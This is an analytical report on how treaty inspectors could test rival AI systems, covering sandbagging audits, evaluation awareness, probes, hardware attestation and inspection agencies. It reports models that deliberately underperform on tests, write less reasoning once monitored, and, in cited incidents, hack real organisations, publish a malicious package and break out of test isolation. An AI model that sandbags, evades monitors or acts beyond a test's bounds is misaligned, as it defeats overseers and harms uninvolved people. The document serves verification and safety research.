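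Training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the GPQA Diamond science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test, so a higher score after training is weak evidence of cheating. A treaty may not need to prove cheating, though. If one example is enough to bring out an ability, the owner can bring it out too, so the parties could count the higher score.

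Inspectors would need new problems for the second test, though. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

The games can't provide a detection rate. They involved ten models and one team of auditors, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same Llama model. All the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own.

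### Evaluation awareness

To sandbag on its own, a model has to recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it raises the possibility that it is being tested. AISI did this before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that the pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is.

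Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it recognises a test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

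The 96% figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If that rate were 90%, suspicion would be only 1.07 times as common in tests as in real jobs (96 ÷ 90) and would barely help the model tell them apart. If the rate were 5%, suspicion would be about 19 times as common in tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how well models can distinguish tests from real use and how inclined they are to do so.

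Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the incident, the model often used faulty reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. If a model this suspicious sandbagged whenever it thought it was in a test, it would also fail at some of its real work, and its owner might notice.

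### What awareness implies for a score

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. To sandbag, a model would also need a reason to do badly and enough skill to fail convincingly. The 96% figure is evidence only that Mythos 5.2 often considers whether it is being tested. That is a reason for inspectors to check the model's capability scores, but not to assume that they are too low.

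Anthropic's 43% is a little more informative because it counts only cases where awareness affected a choice, though that choice may have nothing to do with how well the model performs. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

*Propensities Please* (2026) has a design that could answer this question for capability scores. The researchers give a model harmless questions, first without a note and then with one saying that they belong to a dangerous-capability test. They include only questions that the model got right the first time. If it then gets many wrong, the note is a likely cause.

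Inspectors who borrowed this design should also repeat the questions without the note, because a model that first answered correctly by luck may fail on a second attempt even if it is doing its best. If a model got 95% right on the repeat without the note and 70% with it, the note's effect would be 25 points rather than 30.

A model's written reasoning could also reveal sandbagging, as it did in the maths study, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they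 knew a monitor was watching. A model like Cedar, which has learned through training when to fail, doesn't need to reason about it at all.

### Whether a system could defeat any behavioural test

A sceptic could argue that no behavioural test will work on a sufficiently advanced system. Inspectors see only a system's answers, and a strong system can give the answers that a weak one would give, including the mistakes. If it does this whenever it might be in a test, inspectors will be unable to distinguish it from a weak system.

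Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point more exact:

odds of hiding after the test = odds before × P(answers if strong and hiding) ÷ P(answers if weak)

If a more capable model imitates a less capable one perfectly, both are equally likely to give the observed answers, so the test doesn't change the odds of which one is being tested. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many are asked.

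The argument already has some force for a treaty between rivals, because a developer can make deliberate underperformance much easier. A model acting alone would have to recognise every test and work out how a weaker model would fail, but a password-locked model fails by default, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. Cedar came close to the sceptic's ideal, even though its builders made it from a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters.

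Inspectors can't count on a rival to be careless when faking weakness, although real attempts do have flaws. The trial game's models made some obviously deliberate errors, and Oak raised suspicion by repeatedly misusing its tools. The better ways to address this problem all rely on something other than the system's answers.

### Training with access to the weights

The strongest response to deliberate underperformance is to train the system on the task and test it again, since fine-tuning recovered hidden ability in all three sets of experiments with locked models. This doesn't depend on the owner being honest about what the system can do, but testers need the weights, or supervised use of equipment that can train them, and either correct examples or a way to judge the answers. They also need other evidence that the weights belong to the system the owner actually uses, because retraining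 can't be used to confirm this.

Taylor and colleagues describe two ways a more sophisticated model might resist training. It could fail so consistently that reinforcement learning never finds a good answer to reward. Or it could do well on the training tasks, so that the training changes little, and continue to fail on others. Supervised examples deal with the first problem because they show the model a good answer. To deal with the second, inspectors would have to train and test on the same kind of task, as the auditors should have done with Oak.

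### Inspecting the model's internals

The second reply is to look for signs of deception inside the model. The main tool in the auditing games was the linear probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it plays an honest role and then a dishonest one, and find a simple formula that separates the two. They then apply the formula to the model's activity during the test.

In the first phase, probes pointed to Cedar more clearly than any other method did. Its deception scores were high on many tests, and they fell when the researchers supplied the password. The auditors didn't trust this evidence enough to act on it, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives. The probes didn't work at all on Oak.

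After the games, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever is suppressing a model's performance. The best score with noise averaged about 9% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging and about 4% on tasks where it performed well. The gap was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

Work from 2026 has not made internal inspection dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model to model and struggle to generalise across types of deception.

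Internal inspection requires the weights and a way to record what happens inside the model as it runs. It also assumes that the owner hasn't trained the model to fool the inspectors' tools. The rules of the auditing games forbade the builders to do this, but a state wouldn't be bound by them. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that a bad actor could use its account of how sandbagging works to train models that resist detection. Inspectors could keep some of their methods secret, but the owner might then object that it couldn't check an accusation.

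Probes are probably more useful against a model that sandbags on its own, because its owner would have no reason to train it to evade them. Taylor and colleagues suggest that probes may also work better on a model that understands it is underperforming than on one that has only learned the habit.

### Comparing the score with training compute

Inspectors could also check whether a score is too low for the amount of computation used to train the system. This needs no access to the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models that don't deliberately underperform score about 60 on a test if their training took 10^24 FLOP and about 70 if it took 10^25, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP that scores 40 is five standard deviations below the expected score, and its owner would need to explain why. A model that scores 62 is 1.3 standard deviations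 below, and roughly one in eleven models that weren't underperforming deliberately would score that low. The comparison can therefore detect severe sandbagging but not modest sandbagging.

It also depends on the owner reporting compute honestly. If the owner reported 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, the expected score would fall to 60 and a result of 62 would look normal. A treaty that monitored large training runs might supply the figure independently. The Yew case shows the opposite danger. The auditors expected too much of the model because of its apparent size, and wrongly accused it of deliberate underperformance.

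Inspectors can infer very little from compute alone about how a system declared narrow should score. A drug-design model trained almost entirely on molecules should do badly at law, however much compute was used to train it. To know what score to expect, inspectors would need to know what was in the training data, and they would have to trust the owner's records or find a way to check them.

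## Who would run the tests and why a rival would believe them

A state that receives a test result from its rival has to decide whether to believe it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart set three conditions for a result that a foreign government could rely on:

- the tester has the right model, such as the one the owner actually uses;
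- the test protects both sides' secrets, mainly the owner's weights and the tester's questions;
- the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Scher and Thiergart treat the first two as narrow engineering problems and the third as a long scientific project that includes the difficulties of elicitation and sandbagging. The engineering still has to work against a government that has a large intelligence service and keeps the computers in its own buildings.

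### Fingerprinting a model

Inspectors can check that two models are identical without seeing either of them, by comparing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters whether the file is a one-page letter or the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string.

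Suppose inspectors record the hash of the drug-design system when they test it. A month later they ask the owner for the hash of the system running in the laboratory, and the two match. But the owner calculated the second hash, and could have hashed a stored copy of the approved weights while running a different system.

A trusted execution environment could close this gap. It is protected hardware that runs agreed code, hides the data from outsiders and signs a record of what ran. A treaty test could work like this:

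1. Both governments read and approve the testing code and the code that runs the model.
2. The owner loads its weights in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with its questions. Neither can read the other's material.
3. The hardware hashes the code and the weights, then runs the test.
4. It releases only what the parties agreed to share, such as the score and the hashes.
5. It signs this record with a private key stored in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.
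6. The computers that run the model in daily use also produce signed hashes, and inspectors compare them with those from the test.

Exact matching is a strict standard. If an army improves its convoy planner with an hour of extra training, the new hash will have nothing in common with the old one, and inspectors can't tell from it whether the change was trivial. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure audit trails, which record every version of a model and could show how little one differs from another. They note that developers already often change a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it. An audit trail could support a rule about how much change is allowed. But a small change isn't always harmless, since a few steps of fine-tuning can restore an ability the owner claimed to have removed.

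### How far to trust the hardware

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the hash comparison would take one to four years to develop. Nvidia's trusted execution environment then worked on only one graphics processor (GPU) at a time, and a leading model needs more than one. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs, so a protected model can now run across several.

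The security problem has proved harder. Scher and Thiergart had warned that Nvidia did not design its system to withstand advanced physical attacks. In October 2025, a group including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with those keys can forge the signed record and make an Nvidia GPU appear to be running under protection when it isn't.

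The attack requires physical access to the machine. This reduces the risk for a bank renting computers in another company's guarded data centre, but it doesn't help a treaty inspector, because the state under inspection owns the building and has that access. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure replacement might take several years if existing chips had flaws that nobody could repair.

The signature also depends on the chip's manufacturer, which certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, an American company, to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. China would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia's certificate as proof of what an American laboratory was running, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept one from Huawei. Each side would probably need to be able to pick chips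 at random from a batch and take them apart.

### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors could also let the owner run the tests, then keep the owner's full records and rerun a random sample of the tests. If the owner had falsified 5% of 1,000 recorded answers, a sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one false answer.

The same method can link a model to its training. Inspectors start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat a stretch of the training and check that the result matches the weights the owner declared. This would be valuable for a system declared narrow because it would support the owner's account of its training data.

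GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors, so an honest rerun of a test might not exactly match the original. The parties would have to use software that gives identical results every time, or accept small differences and risk missing a cheat that falls within them. Rerunning a test also wouldn't reveal sandbagging, because it would reproduce the deliberately low score.

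If a system is sold to the public, inspectors can put the same questions to the public version. They would have to use accounts the owner couldn't recognise, because the owner could otherwise send their requests to the certified model and everyone else's to a different one.

### A data centre that both sides trust

The most useful tests for detecting hidden ability involve fine-tuning the model and recording its internal activity. A trusted execution environment is awkward for this, because both sides must approve the code in advance and a good tester changes the plan after each result. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors do this work in a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides believe is very unlikely to leak their secrets.

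*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar facility that could run computations on secret material. Under one scheme, states would also install special-purpose verification hardware in their ordinary data centres. The report assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it. It concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its forecast for AI-enabled weapons is much worse, with only limited verification possible even then.

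No pair of rival states has built such a centre. Testing there would also not show that the tested model is the one the owner uses, because the owner chooses which weights to bring. Inspectors would still need signed hashes from the computers in daily use.

Inspectors could also leak secrets. Anyone who has spent a month training and probing a rival's model will go home knowing a lot about how it works. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties could jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that runs the experiments in place of human inspectors. It could report only the agreed answer. But each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't trained the bot to leak secrets or to overlook certain models.

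### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. The owner publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. Each answer comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

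*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures from tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 GPU can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and another computer can check it in about 17 seconds. Per GPU, proving takes about 72 times as much computation as running the model normally, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

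A government could afford this for an inspection. At the same rates, proving a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would take one GPU about five days and produce roughly 900 GB of proofs. Proving every answer a model gives in daily use would be far too expensive, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing cost. If 1% of the recorded answers came from another model, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The owner would have to record all the model's answers before learning which ones inspectors would check.

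FlashProve is still a prototype. Pogorelec reports that its developers don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. No one has formally verified the program that writes the proofs, which should worry the owner most, because a mistake there could leak the secrets the proof is supposed to hide. Even a perfect proof would show only which model answered, so a sandbagging model can still give a wrong answer with a valid proof attached.

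### Systems that nobody declares

All of these methods compare one declared thing with another, such as the weights in a test with the weights on a known computer. A state could train two models, submit the weaker one and keep the stronger one on undeclared computers at a military base. The weaker model would pass every check, and nobody would have a hash or proof from the stronger one to examine.

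A rival might still infer something about a widely used system from its effects, but Scher and Thiergart note that two important uses, developing better AI and carrying out cyber operations, may be hard to detect. Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and staff interviews might reveal a secret project, though no treaty can guarantee that they will. Remote monitoring can at least show a state's investment in computing and power supplies, as Harack and colleagues note, so a search for undeclared systems has to begin with those.

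Testing declared systems still restricts a state that cheats, because it can't sell a hidden general system or use it openly across its economy. That would matter a great deal to a government that wanted general AI for growth, and much less to one that wanted it for codebreaking.

### Developers and home governments as testers

Even if the right model reaches the test, somebody has to choose the tasks and interpret the results. Each possible tester has a useful advantage and gives the other side some reason for doubt:

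| Tester | Main advantage | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows how to get the best from its own system | Wants permission to keep using it |
| The home government | Can compel its companies to cooperate | May be the party that is cheating |
| The rival government | Has the strongest motive to find a hidden ability | May exaggerate what it finds or copy what it sees |
| A joint team | Both sides see the same evidence | May split along national lines |
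| An international agency | Has no national stake in the answer | Depends on its member states for access |

Developers already test their own models, and inspectors would need their help with scaffolds and tools. But Scher and Thiergart consider self-reported results very weak evidence unless there is some way to check them.

Several governments now have their own testers. The UK's AISI often tests models before release, with the developers' cooperation, and publishes some of the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An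 analysis on the legal website Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

This helps the United States enforce a treaty on its own companies, but gives China little reason to believe American results. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A foreign government would therefore know that the tests existed, but not what they measured or found. A home government's tests are also weakest in the case rivals fear most, where the government itself is hiding a system.

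The European Commission comes closer to compulsory testing by a foreign authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the Commission will often examine foreign models. Its leverage comes from their wish to sell in Europe, so it has none over military systems, which the AI Act exempts anyway, or over models that foreign companies never offer there.

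### Testing a rival's models

States already test their rivals' models when they can get them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek had made its weights public, so CAISI could download them and run the tests on its own servers. It found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. When CAISI used a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

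The evaluation shows that a rival can do serious technical work without the developer's help. But the developer's government might dismiss the findings because the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as evidence of American dominance and warned against relying on foreign AI.

A government competing for customers wants to show that its rival's models are weak. Under a treaty that capped capability, it might instead want to show that they were too strong, either to stop the rival from using them or to justify breaking the cap itself. The models' owner would therefore need the right to watch the test and have somebody repeat it.

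The method also depends on open weights. Without them, the rival could test only the public product and couldn't fine-tune the model to recover hidden ability.

### Joint teams and an international agency

Rival states have let each other's inspectors in before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, to check that no banned missiles left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes this arrangement, which lasted thirteen years. Because each side had people at the other's plant, both had a reason to treat the inspectors properly.

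Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification measures in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many members, institutional inspectors carried out the inspections in 47.4% of cases, since hundreds of states can't easily inspect one another. An agreement limited to the United States and China would therefore have precedent for mutual inspection. A wider treaty would more likely need an agency, and the researchers favour creating a new one. Their figures come from a two-day research event and show which arrangements states chose, not how well those arrangements worked.

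The existing agencies are small for the number of places they inspect:

| Agency | Staff or workload |
|---|---|
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About 100 inspectors, who visited roughly 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities |

The IAEA's figures show an average of a little over two activities per facility each year. An AI agency might need to visit more often because the systems it tests change quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

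In the sandbagging games described earlier, the auditors had 240 working hours for five models, or 48 hours each. If a treaty required tests of 200 declared systems every three months, the same effort would take 38,400 hours a year, or about 24 people working full time. The agency would probably need several times as many, because those auditors got most of their verdicts wrong and their hours didn't include building a cyber range or running a biology trial.

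Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it already loses experienced people. An AI agency with the same rule would train inspectors who then left to work for the companies it inspected.

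The nearest thing to an international testing body is a network of government AI institutes, which first met in November 2024. Its members, which include the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU, have tested models together to compare their methods. This gives them practice at producing results that several governments can accept. The network has no right to inspect anything, and because China is not a member, it has not had to solve the problem of trust between rivals.

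### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

Recent reviews of Anthropic by METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, show that outside testing can be difficult even when the owner cooperates. Anthropic's August risk report argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaviour their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

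They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a rival government reading only that version would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

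Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during its checks. A treaty partner would still want a tester whose findings the owner could not veto or redact.

METR later got much closer. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to the report, Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

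With deeper access, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about a different risk, AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Some of the redactions were hard to even describe without revealing what they covered. METR could share its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. It also reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and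 Anthropic's very uncertain.

More access therefore gave METR a better answer but left outsiders with less of the evidence for it. The conflict was less sharp for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. But a treaty inspector would more often hold secrets that would help a competitor, as METR did that November. The rival would have to accept the inspector's judgement largely on trust, so it would want a say in choosing the inspectors.

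The reviews also lacked agreed questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by asking for narrower claims that an inspector could test, such as "This system completes fewer than 5% of these attacks with a budget of 50 million tokens", rather than claims that call for a judgement, such as "the risk is low".

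### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a system's hacking ability can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller account of what had gone wrong.

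The same outside company built all four tests. Each gave a Claude model a fictional target and secret data to retrieve. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left it connected. As in the Zero Energy tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them had leaked to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its surroundings as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode.

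The company's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. It admitted relying too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, a mistake that inspectors in a hurry could easily make too.

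Even finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. It noticed the missing set in August while gathering records to share with METR, so preparing for outside scrutiny helped expose the fourth case. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Government testers have had accidents too. In the AISI tests where Mythos 5 targeted real people, it took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time. AISI has since stopped doing this. Isolation is not always enough either. Anthropic notes OpenAI's July disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test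 environment.

In a treaty inspection, an accident like these could become an international incident. If a joint team tested a Chinese model and it broke into an American hospital's network, the hospital's defenders would see an intrusion by a Chinese system, and might not learn for days that their own government had helped run the test. The parties would need to give notice of hacking tests, as the 1997 missile defence statements required for tests against ballistic targets. They would also need somebody other than the company that built the test to confirm the network was closed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the requirements that Anthropic set, after its own incidents, for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards.

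Closing the network makes the test less realistic, because a system in real use could search for information and download tools. Inspectors could provide a recorded copy of part of the internet, with some loss of accuracy. They could also use software to watch the system and stop it when it strays. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But the monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

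## Turning test results into a treaty rule

Even when two governments accept the same test result, they may disagree about what should follow from it. If a treaty caps hacking ability at 50 tasks out of 100 and a system completes 49, its owner will call it legal, while the rival will point out that it might complete 52 next time. The parties therefore have to settle four things before anyone runs a test:

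- the threshold, meaning the level of ability that the treaty prohibits;
- the margin, meaning how far below that level restrictions start, to allow for error;
- the presumption, meaning how inspectors treat a system when the results are unclear;
- the consequence, meaning what the owner has to do if inspectors flag its system.

### From a score to a consequence

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because vague wording invites disputes. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Nobody can predict the size of an explosion exactly, so the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

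Agreeing on the number is harder for AI. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, that governments could enforce and that allowed for uncertainty. The experts did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold.

A margin, which starts restrictions at a score below the treaty's limit, makes it less likely that a system over the limit will avoid them by chance. Suppose the limit is a 50% success rate and inspectors set 100 tasks. A system with a true success rate of 52% is over the limit, but it would score below 50 about 31% of the time. If restrictions start at a score of 40, it would avoid them less than 1% of the time. However, a system with a true rate of 45%, which is within the limit, would be restricted about 87% of the time. With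 1,000 tasks, restrictions could start at 48% and give the same protection. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) describes the same problem in factory quality control, where small changes in a measurement near the threshold can reverse a decision. Any allowance for ability that the test failed to bring out would be added to this margin.

Whether to presume that a system is safe or dangerous is a more political choice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a disagreement over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but that one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He wants tests demanding enough that a model's success would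 persuade governments to act. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence that their systems are safe.

A treaty could combine an easy test with a hard one. Inspectors would clear a system that failed the easy test, provided they had ruled out sandbagging, and restrict one that passed the hard test. A presumption would decide the cases in between. When the parties are rivals, there is a good argument for presuming that these systems have the ability, because the owner holds most of the evidence. SALT II treated the Soviet tankers this way, counting each as a bomber until it looked different from one. The MIRI draft has a similar presumption about purpose. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the coalition assumes it was trying to build superintelligence.

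Under the MIRI draft, the parties could go beyond pausing a training run to impose sanctions, and eventually disrupt a project by other means. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a weaker agreement whose parties can't shut down each other's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An accusation would damage a state's reputation only if other states believed it, so the test's error rate matters.

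### A worked example with 200 systems

The following numbers are invented. A treaty covers 200 systems that their owners have declared narrow, and 20 of them have a prohibited ability. The test catches 16 of these 20 (80%) and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 9 of the other 180 (5%).

Inspectors therefore flag 25 systems and clear 175. Of the 25 flagged systems, 9 (36%) lack the ability. Of the 175 cleared systems, 4 have it, so a cleared system still has about a 2.3% chance of having the ability, down from 10% before the test.

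Now suppose the owners hide the ability well enough to cut detection to 30%. The test finds 6 systems and misses 14, so a cleared system has about a 7.6% chance of having the ability (14 ÷ 185), only slightly below the 10% chance before the test. False alarms now make up most of the flagged systems (9 of 15).

Repeating the test helps only with systems that were missed by chance, and it can add false alarms. If all 4 misses in the first round were due to chance, a second round would miss only 20% of those systems, or less than one on average. But misses often share a cause. Suppose the owners of three of the systems have password-locked them, and only the fourth was missed by chance. The same test will miss the three locked systems however often inspectors run it. If a flag in any round counts and false alarms are random, the number of false alarms rises from 9 after one round to about 18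 after two and 72 after ten.

| Test | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Chance that a cleared system has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 16 | 4 | 9 | 2.3% |
| One round, with concealment | 6 | 14 | 9 | 7.6% |
| One round with a wider margin, catching 95% and wrongly flagging 15% | 19 | 1 | 27 | 0.6% |
| Two rounds, all misses due to chance | 19 | 1 | 18 | 0.5% |
| Two rounds, three systems locked | 17 | 3 | 18 | 1.8% |

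A different kind of test helps more. Suppose inspectors in the concealment case fine-tune all 185 cleared systems and test them again. If this catches 80% of the 14 hidden ones, about 3 remain, and the chance that a system still cleared is a hidden one falls to about 1.7%. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that combining independent methods improves the odds of finding a secret data centre.

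In practice, nobody would know that 20 of the 200 systems had the ability. A suspicious government might believe that 100 did. Even if it fully accepted the test's error rates, the same arithmetic would then give a 17% chance (20 ÷ 115) that a cleared system had the ability. An owner will also try hardest to hide the systems that matter most to it, so the ones the test misses may be worse than average.

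Whether a 2.3% chance is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives a standard rule for approving a product, which in treaty terms would be to clear a system only if:

chance that it has the ability ≤ cost of a wrongful restriction ÷ (cost of a wrongful clearance + cost of a wrongful restriction)

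If a wrongful clearance is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful restriction, the highest acceptable chance that a clearance is wrong is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, so a 2.3% chance is acceptable but a 7.6% chance is too high. If it is 50 times as harmful, the limit falls to 2.0%, and the test can't justify clearing any system, even without concealment. The owner bears most of the harm from a wrongful restriction and the rival bears most of the harm from a wrongful clearance, so they will want different limits.

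More than a third of the flags are wrong even in the honest case, so an automatic ban or public accusation would be a mistake. A flag should first lead to a deeper test, and the system should be restricted until its owner allows the test.

### Counting every version of a model

Many of the 200 systems would probably be versions of the same few models, so the parties could adapt the type rule from SALT II. The 1991 START I treaty also counted missiles by type, according to the text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor. It counted each missile of a new type as carrying the most warheads with which its owner had flight-tested that type. For AI, once any version of a model showed a prohibited ability, all versions would count as having it.

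This would make concealment harder. If a model has five versions and the test has a 30% chance of detecting each one, the chance of missing all five is only 17% (0.7^5), as long as the misses don't share a cause. But a false alarm on one version would also count against the whole family. Five compliant versions have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so inspectors would have to confirm a result before applying it to the family.

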